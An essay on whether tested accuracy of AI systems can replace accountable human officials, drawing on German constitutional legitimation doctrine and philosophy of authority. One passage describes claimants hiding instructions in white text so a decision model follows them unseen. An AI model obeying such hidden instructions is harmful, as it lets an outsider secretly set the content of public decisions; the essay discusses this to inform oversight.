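# Accountable deciders or verified outputs: what AI oversight can exchange for what

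## Two kinds of requirement: on the decider and on the decision

Governments, hospitals, banks and armies use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a person then signs. Some of this software applies fixed rules, but a growing share is artificial intelligence (AI), which derives its rules from data. Lawmakers who worry about the results tend to require that a human take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, collected more than forty such policies. Lawmakers can instead set a standard for the decisions and allow any decider, human or not, whose decisions meet it. How far such a standard can replace a human decider depends heavily on what the human was there to contribute.

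Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year and has software that recommends an answer to each. The office could have an official read every recommendation and sign every decision. Five officials working 220 days a year would each sign about 90 decisions a day, or one every five minutes. Or the office could let the software decide alone, provided regular tests on a random sample show an error rate of at most 2 percent. The figures are invented, but the choice is common.

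A *decider requirement* is a rule about who must make or approve a decision. It may concern the person's office, competence, power to override the software or duty to answer for the result. An example would be a rule that only an appointed official may refuse a claim. When a Colorado state agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal effects, trained people with authority to alter those decisions must review them. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act required at least two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acted on it.

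An *output requirement* is a rule about the decision itself. Examples are the 2 percent limit, a rule that every refusal must conform to the benefits statute, and a rule that the error rate must be the same for men and women. Real proposals often mix the two kinds. Crootof and colleagues, for example, sketch a scheme for police use of facial recognition in which the government buys only systems above a minimum accuracy and trains the people who check the matches.

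*Substitution* means relaxing a decider requirement in return for a stricter output requirement. It can be complete, as when the benefits office drops the official's signature once the software passes its tests. Anyone who defends this must believe that the official was there only to produce good decisions. Substitution can also be partial, so that better test results reduce human involvement only to a fixed minimum. For example, the software might grant claims alone while an official still signs each refusal. If both requirements are necessary, no substitution is possible. A driver needs a licence and a roadworthy car, and a better car does not make up for a missing licence.

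### What the human is there for

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a lawmaker might want the human to fill. The human may correct the system's results, take over when it breaks down, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected or carry responsibility. Less obviously, the human may serve as a token that somebody has done something about the risk, slow the process down, keep a job that software would otherwise take, or help people deal with the machine. One person often fills several of these roles at once, and lawmakers rarely state which they intend. The powers that the person needs depend on the role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas explaining decisions requires only insight into the system.

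For the question of substitution, six purposes matter most.

| What the human is there for | What the human needs | What an output requirement can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Power to change the result | The whole job, where someone can establish the right answer |
| Using discretion | Knowledge of the case and freedom to choose | Exclude unlawful choices, without choosing between lawful ones |
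| Giving reasons | Insight into how the system reached its result | Demand reasons with each decision, if someone can check them |
| Hearing the person | Time to listen and power to act on it | Little; a right to contest does more |
| Answering for the result | Power, information, judgment and time | Supply the standard, but nobody to answer under it |
| Taking the blame | Presence | Nothing |

The easiest case is an official who is there only to catch errors, because only the number of remaining errors matters. Crootof and colleagues accept that performance metrics and audits can serve this goal without involving a person in each case. They add that professions with jobs to protect like to argue from error correction, and that requiring better algorithms could address the same concern. This all assumes there is a *ground truth*, a correct answer against which a tester can score the output.

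That presupposition is weaker when the decision involves judgment about circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming blood transfusions are available. A physician has to adjust the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Better software could probably prompt for this information. Discretion in the legal sense, the freedom to choose between several lawful decisions in the same case, is a harder problem. If the statute lets the benefits office waive a repayment in cases of hardship, waiving it and insisting on it may both be lawful, in which case a tester can't score either decision as wrong.

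An output requirement can make the software attach reasons to every refusal, but those reasons may not be the real ones. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human who does not understand the basis for a system's recommendation can offer only a rationalisation after the fact. An explanation generated by the software could be a rationalisation too.

In the strong version of the argument from dignity, having a person decide is itself a form of respect for the claimant, regardless of how accurate the decisions are. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person matters because of what they do, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the claimant object. A right to contest the decision might then be enough. If 4 percent of claimants used it, the benefits office would hear 4,000 cases a year instead of signing 100,000. Somebody would still have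 to hear those cases and have the power to reverse the result, so the requirement on the decider would still apply, but at a later stage.

Accountability for the result is also hard to replace, though less so than it may seem. An error limit establishes whether the benefits office has met its standard, but it does not make anyone responsible for explaining a failure to the claimant or paying for it. The responsible party need not be the official who handled the file. Crootof and colleagues suggest making companies bear the costs of the harmful technologies they use. If the organisation is accountable in this way, the individual signature matters less.

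### The moral crumple zone

Taking the blame is easy to confuse with answering for the result because both appear on paper as a signature. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the people who built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

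Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but they were acting on false readings in a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the part that first clogged. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

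Crootof and colleagues give a starker example from 2017, when the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

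*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of how such arrangements fail, argues that many failures lie outside the human's control, and that the law should take this into account when assigning responsibility instead of producing scapegoats. An output requirement cannot provide a scapegoat. That is hardly an objection to it, but it gives some organisations a reason to keep a human signature even where the signature improves nothing. Whether the person who signs is a scapegoat depends on whether they had the means to decide otherwise. An official who has five minutes per claim and cannot see how the software works probably lacks those means.

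### Being in the loop and overseeing

The signing official is usually called a *human in the loop*, a person who must act before each decision takes effect. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective to meet this definition, because laws so often put people into the process without making sure that they can do anything useful.

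In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human *on* the loop by their causal role in the decision. When an official is in the loop, no payment goes out without their signature. A supervisor on the loop can stop or change payments that otherwise go out by default. *Human oversight*, as Baum and Laux define it, requires more than holding either position. The overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and have a real ability to monitor the system and intervene, so that the risks fall substantially. An official who clicks "approve" 90 times a day without judgment is therefore in the loop but does not provide oversight, and a well-prepared supervisor who touches few cases may protect claimants better. Baum and Laux also define the overseer as outside the chain of decision, which is debatable, although they allow one person to hold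 both roles and warn of the conflict. The most useful part of their definition is the ability to monitor, understand, override and stop a system, which a person can have without acting in each case.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) complains that suppliers and commentators exploit the gap by using "human in the loop" to suggest safety, much as "greenwashing" suggests environmental virtue, without saying what the human does or achieves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the gap is widening with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Agents produce material faster than users can review it, and users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even against other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues add that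 a reviewer who sees only the agent's outputs will miss errors, and that testing before deployment cannot cover everything an agent might do. They offer this as a case for better human oversight, but it is equally a warning against relying on output requirements, since a test that examines only outputs may miss the same errors as the reviewer.

Making a human decider effective takes a lot of regulation. Crootof and colleagues describe US rules for systems that stop trains automatically, which require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, give timely feedback on what the system is doing and why, and limit the information the operator has to process. A comparison between deciders and outputs therefore has to specify what kind of decider it means. A tested error limit may easily be better than an official who signs off on a decision every five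 minutes, but that doesn't show it is better than an official with training, time and authority, who would also cost far more.

### One decision and the average

An official signs for each claim, but the error limit applies to the year's claims as a whole. At 2 percent, the benefits office may decide 2,000 of its 100,000 claims wrongly and still comply. If its officials used to get 5 percent wrong, 3,000 fewer people get a wrong decision, which is a strong argument for the change. But the people who suffer the remaining errors may not be the same people as before. Suppose 4,000 of the claimants are self-employed, and the software gets 1,200 of their claims wrong but only 800 of the other 96,000. The overall error rate is 2 percent, but it is 30 percent for the self-employed and below 1 percent for everyone else. A rule requiring equal error rates across groups would expose this only if someone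 counted the self-employed separately.

An average also doesn't show what kind of mistake the system makes. Wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one differ in seriousness, and, as Crootof and colleagues note, efforts to reduce one kind of error usually increase the other. A limit on total errors lets whoever tunes the software decide how to balance the two.

Some output requirements apply to each case. A claimant whom the office wrongly refuses can invoke the statute but not the 2 percent limit. Forms of human involvement also differ in whether they can affect the case at hand. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches in real time can still change the current decision, while someone who reviews last week's results or sets limits in advance can shape only future ones. They recommend giving these tasks to different people, so that an independent reviewer of the overall pattern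 makes up for what the front-line official is too close to see.

### Input and output legitimacy

Political science has a related pair of terms, *input legitimacy* and *output legitimacy*. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made them familiar with a 1970 book, as Frankfurter Hefte's *Interdependent and Bogged Down* recounts, and in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) he tied them to Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Input legitimacy comes from government "by the people", through elections and participation, and output legitimacy comes from government "for the people", through solving their problems. The terms match deciders and decisions only loosely, since a rule that the decider be competent has little to do with elections, and an error limit enacted by a parliament has some input legitimacy.

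Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI in government and reports an experiment on how people weigh the two kinds of requirement. Participants earned money and owed a 30 percent tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax, which suggests that they valued input. But most also believed, correctly, that others would vote for recipients they themselves could accept. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly as a means to the outcome. If that carries over to public decisions, it favours substitution, although choosing where a tax goes is quite different from having an official judge one's own claim. The experiment also doesn't address the legal question,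 since a constitution such as Germany's can require both a properly appointed official and a decision bound by statute, even if citizens would trade one for the other.

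## German constitutional doctrine on who decides and what binds the decision

Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and other votes and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. German courts and scholars have built on this provision the most detailed legal theory of how far rules about a decision can make up for weakness in the decider. They developed it for ministries, town councils and water boards. The theory applies only to public power, so it constrains a government that wants to replace officials with tested software but not a bank that automates its lending. Article 79(3) forbids amending the principles in Article 20, so even a unanimous parliament could not change the constitution to get around them.

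Kley's *Kontexte der Demokratie* traces the theory to Roman Herzog and Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, law professors who also served as judges on the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). Herzog argued in 1971 that the organisation of the state is democratically legitimate if a complete chain connects each of its organs to the people. Böckenförde required that every exercise of state power be traceable to the people, and that the organs answer to the people and remain under their control. On this account, the constitution gives the administration a basic legitimation by establishing it, but that alone does not entitle a particular official to take a particular decision. The official also needs *personal legitimation*, which comes from the appointment, and the decision needs *substantive legitimation*, which comes from whatever fixes its content in advance or corrects it afterwards.

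### The chain of appointments

Citizens elect the parliament, and the minister answers to it. The minister appoints a regional director, the director appoints the head of the benefits office, and the head appoints the official who signs refusals. As *The Principle of Democracy* (Becker 2003) describes this chain, each person who appoints must be closer to parliamentary control than the person appointed, and a minister directly responsible to parliament must be at the top. If one person in the chain lacks a valid appointment, nobody further down can derive legitimation from them. Skill cannot replace appointment, so a retired judge who decided claims flawlessly without being appointed would have no personal legitimation.

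The requirement covers all official acts that have the character of a decision. Becker includes internal acts that prepare a binding decision or contribute to it, which matters for software that only recommends. Scholars dispute how far back the preparation reaches. Brandl-Michel (2021), in *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, describes some who would include even gathering information, because whoever selects the information can steer the result. Brandl-Michel objects that this has no natural stopping point, and cites an author who counts the architecture of office rooms among the influences on administrative decisions. Brandl-Michel considers it simpler to look at the final decision and ask what information the authority may base it on and what guarantees that the information is neutral. Either way, the benefits office can't avoid the question by calling the software's output a recommendation.

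### What binds the decision

Parliament determines the content of decisions mainly by statute. Regulations rank below statutes, as do the instructions that a superior can give in a single case. Officials must also report upwards, and parliament can summon ministers, question them, set up inquiries and, as a last resort, vote the chancellor out. The official's own contribution to a decision is whatever these rules and controls leave open, and according to Brandl-Michel, this contribution is what needs personal legitimation.

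Brandl-Michel distinguishes supervision of legality, where a higher authority checks only whether a decision was lawful, from supervision of the merits, where it can also tell the official to decide differently within the law. The rule of law requires supervision of legality. Of the two, only supervision of the merits contributes specifically to democratic legitimation, because it lets the hierarchy shape what the official decides. An auditor who confirms that the software's refusals comply with the benefits statute is doing something close to a legality check, which is useful but does not give the minister control over the content of the refusals. The minister has that control only if someone in the hierarchy can instruct the system and the system follows the instruction.

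In a 1995 ruling quoted by Kley, the Constitutional Court reasoned that officials must be able to act on the government's behalf and under its instructions, because only then can the government take responsibility for the matter before the people and parliament.

### How far one strand can make up for the other

The personal and substantive strands must together reach a sufficient *level of legitimation*. Brandl-Michel considers this the step that decides cases, because lawyers who disagree about the individual elements often agree about the result until they have to say how much legitimation is enough. According to Becker, the central rule is that each strand can compensate for the other but cannot wholly replace it.

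Becker's example is a long chain of appointments offset by a detailed statute. Suppose six appointments lie between the minister and a clerk in a district benefits office. Parliament can hardly be said to have chosen the clerk, but the statute sets an income ceiling of €1,200 a month, requires six months' residence and fixes the payment, so the clerk only has to establish the facts and do the arithmetic. Now suppose the statute instead lets the authority help people "in special need". An official whom the minister appointed personally and can instruct at any time could probably still apply it. If the distant clerk had to apply it, both strands of legitimation would be weak and the overall level might be too low.

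It helps to think of the strands as multiplied rather than added, though nobody has quantified them. If they were added, a sufficiently dense statute could compensate for having no appointed official at all. But if they are multiplied, a zero in one makes the product zero, however large the other is. An official's standing cannot replace a statute either. As Engel notes, any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit statutory basis, so even a minister cannot rely on closeness to parliament alone to refuse someone a benefit they are entitled to. German doctrine therefore permits partial but not complete substitution.

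### The rulings of 1990, 1995 and 2002

On 31 October 1990 the Court struck down two state laws that would have let foreigners vote in local elections. Schleswig-Holstein's law would have admitted citizens of six European countries to municipal elections after five years' residence, and Hamburg's would have admitted all foreigners to district assembly elections after eight. The Court held that "the people" in Article 20(2) are German citizens, so votes from anyone else cannot confer legitimation. This excludes many people who are subject to the decisions. When the Bremische Bürgerschaft, the parliament of the state of Bremen, later examined a similar extension, it counted 81,743 foreigners among 661,301 inhabitants at the end of 2011, about 12 percent.

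Critics of the 1990 rulings argued that legitimation should come from everyone permanently subject to state power, because democracy follows from human dignity, which citizens and foreigners share. Under the rulings, benefit claimants' satisfaction with the software that decides their claims cannot replace an appointment or a statute, because claimants are not the people in the constitutional sense.

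The 1995 ruling concerned a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave staff councils, which represent public employees, a say in internal measures. If an office and its staff council could not agree, a conciliation board decided. The board had equal numbers from both sides and an independent chair, and no minister could instruct it. The highest authority could overturn the board's decision only where its effects on the public substantially involved the government's responsibility. The Court thought the law went too far and set out a graded scheme, which Becker summarises.

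| What the decision mainly concerns | How far staff may take part | What appointed officials must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions, typically with no effect on the public task | Very far, with the statute alone supplying the legitimation | The possibility of intervening |
| Working conditions, with effects on the public task | They may share in the decision | The last word |
| The public task, with unavoidable effects on staff | Only without binding effect | Accountability to parliament, without substantial restriction |

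For decisions by mixed bodies, the Court added the *double majority* rule. A majority must support the decision, and people with full personal legitimation must make up most of that majority. On a board of five ministry appointees and four staff nominees, a proposal backed by two appointees and all four nominees fails despite its six votes, because the appointees are a minority of those in favour. A proposal backed by three appointees and two nominees passes with five votes. Becker points out that the rule prevents the staff from pushing a proposal through but not from blocking one, since the four nominees need only one appointee to vote with them against it.

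Refusing a benefit is part of the public task, so if the scheme carried over to software, the software could only advise. For working conditions, the Court accepted a statute as the source of legitimation so long as an appointed official could step in, which is close to what Baum and Laux would call a human on the loop. But the Court made this concession for employees, and Becker thinks their role needs a justification elsewhere in the constitution, perhaps in the principle of the welfare state or in the employees' own fundamental rights. Software has no such rights. Anyone who wants to apply the concession to an automated system needs some other constitutional reason for it.

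In 2002 the Court relaxed the demand in a case about the Emschergenossenschaft and the Lippeverband, which manage water in two river areas of North Rhine-Westphalia. The state, the municipalities and the companies that use the water or make it harder to manage must belong to these associations. A reform in 1990 gave the workforce a third of the seats on their councils and boards of directors. The members' assembly elects these representatives, but it is not part of the chain that leads to parliament. Yet the associations exercise public power, such as issuing orders about the use of private land.

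The Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the reform on 5 December 2002. According to the ruling's headnotes, Article 20(2) leaves room for forms of organisation other than direct state administration and local government. Self-administration by the people concerned complements the democratic principle, and the legislature may use it to bring in outside expertise and achieve its statutes' purposes more effectively. The associations may make binding decisions only to the extent that this leaves the self-determination of the whole people intact. The Court also relied on the facts that a statute had created the associations, that the workforce held a minority of the seats, and that other bodies supervised the decisions.

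The Court let people without a full chain of appointments share in public power in associations that manage their members' common affairs, partly because those people had useful knowledge. A supporter of automation might see an opening in that reasoning, but the Court kept the strict requirement of a full chain for ordinary state administration, which includes benefits offices.

Becker thinks that the Court was wrong even about the water associations. He arg​ues that it confused a legal principle with the political ideal of self-determination, and that it treated the founding statute as a substitute for the missing appointments, although a statute belongs to the substantive strand. The better justification for such associations is that the framers of the Basic Law knew them and mentioned some of them in the text. This does not justify seats for the workforce, which the framers did not know.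 Becker thinks the employees' knowledge is a reason to let them inform the board, but not to give them votes. Similarly, if software has more knowledge than the officials who use it, that is a good reason to consult it but not enough reason to let it decide.

In the Court's defence, its safeguards left the whole people with considerable influence over the associations, and Becker's historical argument would make the constitution rather dependent on which institutions happened to exist in 1949.

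### Accuracy and the will of parliament

Substantive legitimation means that the content of a decision traces back to parliament. So even if tests show that the benefits software gives the right answer in 99 percent of claims, it does not follow that its decisions have a great deal of substantive legitimation, or more than the officials' decisions have.

The 99 percent figure is evidence that the software follows the will of parliament only if somebody worked out the answer to each test claim from the statute itself. If the testers used past decisions by officials as the right answers, the software has learned to reproduce the habits of the office, which parliament never enacted. If they checked whether claimants found work within a year, they scored the software against a goal that the statute may not contain.

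Even then, the figure measures how often decisions agree with the statute, not whether the statute governs them. If claimants in three postcodes nearly always earn more than the ceiling, the software might learn to refuse them without looking at their income. Almost all of these refusals would be correct, but none would rest on the rule that parliament made. If parliament then raised the ceiling, a clerk could apply the new figure the next morning, while the software would continue to refuse the three postcodes until somebody noticed and retrained it. An official who misreads the statute in five claims out of a hundred makes five unlawful decisions, which a court can annul. Those decisions still have democratic legitimation, because the statute binds the official and a superior can correct the official. The software's refusals lack it even when they are correct.

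The test measures something closer to output legitimacy, meaning government that solves people's problems. In *Patterns of Legitimacy*, Klafki (2024) distinguishes this from legitimacy of content because complex regulatory questions usually have more than one acceptable answer and because output legitimacy depends on empirical findings. Klafki welcomes such findings as a prompt for legal reform but insists that fundamental principles may not give way to supposed output legitimacy.

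Accuracy is still relevant to the substantive strand, however. One argument for the water associations was that parliament's will takes effect only when someone carries out the statute, so better implementation serves democracy. Engel makes a similar point about AI: many uncontested rules fail because the administration lacks the means to apply them, often more so for some groups than for others, and language models could make enforcement much cheaper. Software that correctly processed claims officials never get to would extend the statute's reach. Parliament could also set the error limit by statute, specifying how many wrongful refusals it will accept to avoid one wrongful payment. That would be much better than leaving the choice to whoever tunes the software, and it would strengthen the substantive strand, but it would not change the personal strand.

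### The official who authorises the software

Software holds no office, so it has no personal legitimation. The obvious remedy is to attribute its decisions to the official who approved the software, who has a place in the chain of legitimation. None of the rulings of 1990, 1995 and 2002 dealt with software, so whether this remedy works has to be inferred from the chain's purpose.

Attributing a machine's decisions to an official works well for simple machines. Engel mentions that traffic lights replaced police officers long ago. An appointed official fixed the sequence of the lights, and each red phase carries out that official's decision. Likewise, when a program multiplies the number of children in a household by a statutory rate, the official has in effect decided all the cases in advance, much as a minister does with a general instruction to clerks.

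By contrast, an official who approves a system that derived its own rules from data has only a test report showing 99 percent accuracy. If the system decides 100,000 claims a year, the official has accepted about 1,000 wrong decisions without knowing which ones, and does not know on what grounds the system reaches the other 99,000. The training data and the developer's choices now determine everything the statute leaves open, which is the part of the decision that required the official's personal legitimation in the first place.

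The developer is usually a private company. Engel observes that nearly all serious competitors in large language models come from the United States or China, and that their models contain undisclosed moral positions that can be hard to change. In a 2025 study, Engel and colleagues gave four models versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people costs the life of one. In the two harder versions, three models readily sacrificed the one person, while Claude was very reluctant. When told which moral principle to apply, Gemini followed the instruction well and Mistral did so to some extent, but Llama's answers hardly changed and it was difficult to get Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds. Engel concludes that realigning a model is possible but that legislators should not expect neutrality. Later models may well follow instructions better. Still, if instructions are part of what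 connects a decision to parliament, an office has to show that its system follows them, and a high accuracy score does not show this.

The system may also follow instructions from the wrong person. Engel describes claimants who hide an instruction in white text on a white page, so that the model reads it without the official seeing it. If the model follows the instruction, the claimant has determined the content of the decision without anyone in the administration knowing.

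One can fairly object that human clerks are opaque too. Engel concedes that the brain is no easier to inspect than a language model, and attributes the difference to thousands of years of experience in dealing with other people. A superior can ask a clerk for the file, tell the clerk to stop refusing a certain kind of claim, and discipline a clerk who continues. With some effort, an office could reproduce most of these ordinary abilities for software.

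A reasonable test, derived from the Court's demand that the government be able to take responsibility, is whether a minister asked by a member of parliament about one refused claim can find out which rule the refusal rests on and order that the next claim of the same kind be decided differently. If so, and if the statute leaves little open, the chain of legitimation can probably run through the official who authorised the system, at least where appointed officials can also take over individual cases. If the minister can only give the error rate for the year, the chain is broken, even though a properly appointed official signed the authorisation. Where the statute grants discretion, the authorising official cannot have exercised it for cases that nobody had yet seen, and German administrative law bars full automation there.

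Parliament might try to avoid the problem by naming the software in a statute. Winfried Kluth argues similarly that the statute founding a self-administering body already selects its decision-makers in the abstract. Becker answers that this presupposes a parliament free to give its powers away, and that it merges the two strands without justification. For software, the second objection seems decisive. The statute would count twice, once for binding the decision and once for appointing the decider, and the rule that neither strand can wholly replace the other would have no effect.

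### Objections to the chain itself

All of this assumes that the chain of appointments is worth preserving, which Kley doubts. Kley thinks that the double majority leads to formalistic recounting, and also makes a historical argument. *Legitimation* was originally a monarchical term for the way a dynasty handed down a God-given title from one generation to the next. German monarchists of the nineteenth century used it against the sovereignty of the people, and after 1918 jurists carried it over to the republic. The chain still hands authority down, but it now starts with parliament. This history is a weak objection, because a concept with a bad origin can still be useful, and because voters can remove the parliament at the top of the chain, whereas nobody could vote out a dynasty.

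Kley's other, more serious complaint is that the Court finds a substitute whenever the chain would make a sensible institution impossible. It did so for the water associations. It also accepted the instructions of chambers of notaries as a sufficient tie to democracy, and for the federal film subsidy agency it accepted that parliament could exercise control in some other way. Kley finds no criteria for when a substitute is good enough, and concludes that the chain has become a superfluous theoretical superstructure.

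The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 30. Juli 2019* (2019), headnotes to a judgment on the European banking union, require a minimum of democratic legitimation and control for independent agencies and allow only limited modifications. Effective judicial review and rights of control that give parliament specific influence over the authority can compensate for gaps in influence. The headnotes do not list measured performance as a way to compensate. An automated benefits system could be designed to provide both judicial review and parliamentary control, but the headnotes leave open how much of either is enough.

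Another group of critics, among them the administrative lawyers Hans-Heinrich Trute and Veith Mehde, would count many more sources of legitimation. Brandl-Michel reports that they find it implausible that a single act of appointment should guarantee anything about an official's conduct years later. They look instead at the authority's organisation, procedures, budget and, most relevant here, its results. In judging results, Trute counts only how far the authority achieves its legal tasks, whereas Mehde also counts public acceptance, as a subordinate factor and within the limits of the law. Tested accuracy fits Trute's version quite well, provided that the test follows the statute.

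Brandl-Michel replies to the argument from acceptance that a dictatorship may also want its subjects to be content, and private companies work hard to satisfy customers who depend on them, but nobody would call the resulting decisions democratic. This objection has less force against Trute, who would measure the fulfilment of tasks set by law. But even Trute and Mehde use results only to supplement other sources of legitimation. Even on the theory most favourable to output requirements, then, a good test result could reduce but not eliminate what the office needs from its officials.

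Engel's account offers defenders of automation their most promising argument. Ideally, every act of government has both personal and substantive legitimation, but constitutional practice relaxes this requirement somewhat. Private entities, for instance, may exercise delegated powers if this is explicitly justified, such as by their superior expertise. Engel does not say that an AI system's accuracy could serve as such a justification, and concludes only that AI may raise or lower legitimacy depending on how governments use it. The argument that accuracy could suffice would be easiest to make for a narrow task governed by a detailed statute, where the software demonstrably made far fewer errors than the officials it replaced, and much harder to make for all of a ministry's refusals. A private entity with delegated powers also has managers whom the state can question and whose powers it can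 withdraw, so a defender of the analogy would have to say who takes their place.

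## Philosophical arguments about correct decisions and rightful deciders

German doctrine determines what a government may do, but someone who accepts it as law could still think it bad policy. Perhaps a chain of appointments isn't worth having if it keeps out a decider that makes fewer mistakes. That depends on what entitles anyone to decide for other people.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known argument that deciding well can be enough. According to Raz's *normal justification thesis*, one party has legitimate authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first party's directives than by working things out alone. A hiker has good reason to avoid avalanches, for instance, and will probably manage it better by obeying the avalanche service's closures than by inspecting the snow. Viehoff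 (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, sets out an argument of this kind, roughly as follows:

1. An expert on some matter, relative to another person, is someone whose judgments about it are more reliable than that person's.
2. People have reason to meet the moral requirements that already apply to them as well as they can, within reasonable limits of time and cost.
3. Following a more reliable judge is a permissible way of doing so.

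The conclusion is that people have reason to follow the expert's directives and set their own judgment aside.

These steps don't require the expert to hold an office or be human. If the steps are sound, software that meets a strict enough output requirement has authority for that reason alone, and verified outputs can fully replace accountable deciders.

In the benefits office, the argument applies most directly to the official, who has a duty to apply the statute correctly. An official who gets 95 percent of claims right would fulfil that duty better by following software that gets 98 percent right. The argument applies less directly to claimants. They should take only what they are entitled to, and the software may judge that better than they can, but they don't decide their own claims.

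Viehoff denies that reliability is enough to establish authority. An expert is supposed to make up for other people's weaker judgment, but can't do so if those people need equally good judgment to identify the expert. Suppose an official working alone decides 90 percent of difficult claims correctly and can defer to one of two products, one that gets 98 percent right and another that gets 70 percent right. An official who picks between them at random and then defers will average 84 percent. Deferring improves accuracy only if the official would pick the better product more than about 71 percent of the time.

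Viehoff thinks people disagree too much about who the experts are in politics for any expert to have general authority. This may be less of a problem for software, because comparing two published error rates is much easier than comparing the wisdom of two politicians. But the comparison helps only people who have good reason to trust whoever did the testing.

Viehoff also distinguishes between a duty to obey experts because they are experts and a practice of giving offices to experts. Under that practice, a weaker candidate who gets the job still has the authority that goes with it. Voters and designers of institutions may still prefer competent people. By the same reasoning, a good test record could be an excellent reason for a parliament or ministry to adopt a system without itself giving anyone the right to use it.

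### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a conclusion close to full substitution without a general theory of authority. Huq considers decisions in which the American state grants benefits or uses coercion, and argues in effect:

1. A right to a human decision needs a justification, such as greater accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, better-reasoned and more individual treatment, or benefits to society at large.
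2. None of these supports a general right, because human deciders often do no better or because some other measure would serve the purpose.
3. Many machine decisions are badly flawed, but the remedy for a flawed machine is usually a better machine.

Huq therefore argues that people should have a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. He uses "well-calibrated" in a non-statistical sense, to mean that the system at least avoids flawed training data and meets common standards of performance, and that it respects due process, privacy and equality.

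The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position access to such an official. Huq points out, however, that people the system correctly refused will appeal too, and that wealth or education may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals.

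Suppose the benefits software refuses 20,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 4,000 people appeal, of whom 400 are entitled to benefits. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrongful refusals but also reverses 10 percent of the correct ones, the appeals fix 320 errors and create 360, leaving the office with more mistakes than before. This is a good argument against assuming that review improves accuracy, but accuracy is a measure that weights all mistakes equally. If wrongly refusing someone is even a fifth worse than wrongly paying someone, these appeals do more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of hearing them.

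Huq's other main example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. These findings are worrying, but they do not measure accuracy, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare with.

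Huq later wrote in Psyche that the right is less to a correct decision than to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, and that review should therefore look at the instrument's overall performance as well as at single cases. So a system could wrongly refuse Taylor without violating this right. Many people would find that hard to accept, although a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a correct one either.

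Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human and machine decisions don't answer the same question, so they can't be compared simply by counting errors. They say that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable information, which changes the nature of the decision, and that algorithms may never be ready for the moral and emotional side of judging people. The objection about quantification is somewhat weaker now that language models can read letters and case notes, but it still applies wherever a test scores only the part of the decision that is easy to score.

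Huq himself does not want machines to make morally charged judgments, or to decide where there is nothing measurable to predict. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, at least in some areas.

### The expert and the boss

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the *expert/boss fallacy*. In a debate in Cato Unbound (2006) about whether economists should have more say than other voters, Estlund objected that some principle has to connect expertise with authority, and that being right does not supply one. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives the reasoning behind this:

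1. A justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, which excludes views such as a belief in one's own race's right to rule.
2. Some qualified points of view will doubt any given claim to political expertise, even if the claim is true.

It follows that expertise cannot justify rule, even when the experts know best. Estlund's example is religion. One religion may well be true and have consequences for what the law should be, but this would not entitle its followers to rule people who reasonably doubt it.

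Accuracy still matters on this view. If fairness were all that made democracy valuable, tossing a coin between two policies would do just as well and cost less. Estlund compares democracy with a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict merely because the jailer thinks the jury got it wrong, but this duty depends on trials tending to get the answer right. So a decision procedure need not be the most accurate one available, but it must be reasonably accurate, and this must be recognisable from all qualified points of view.

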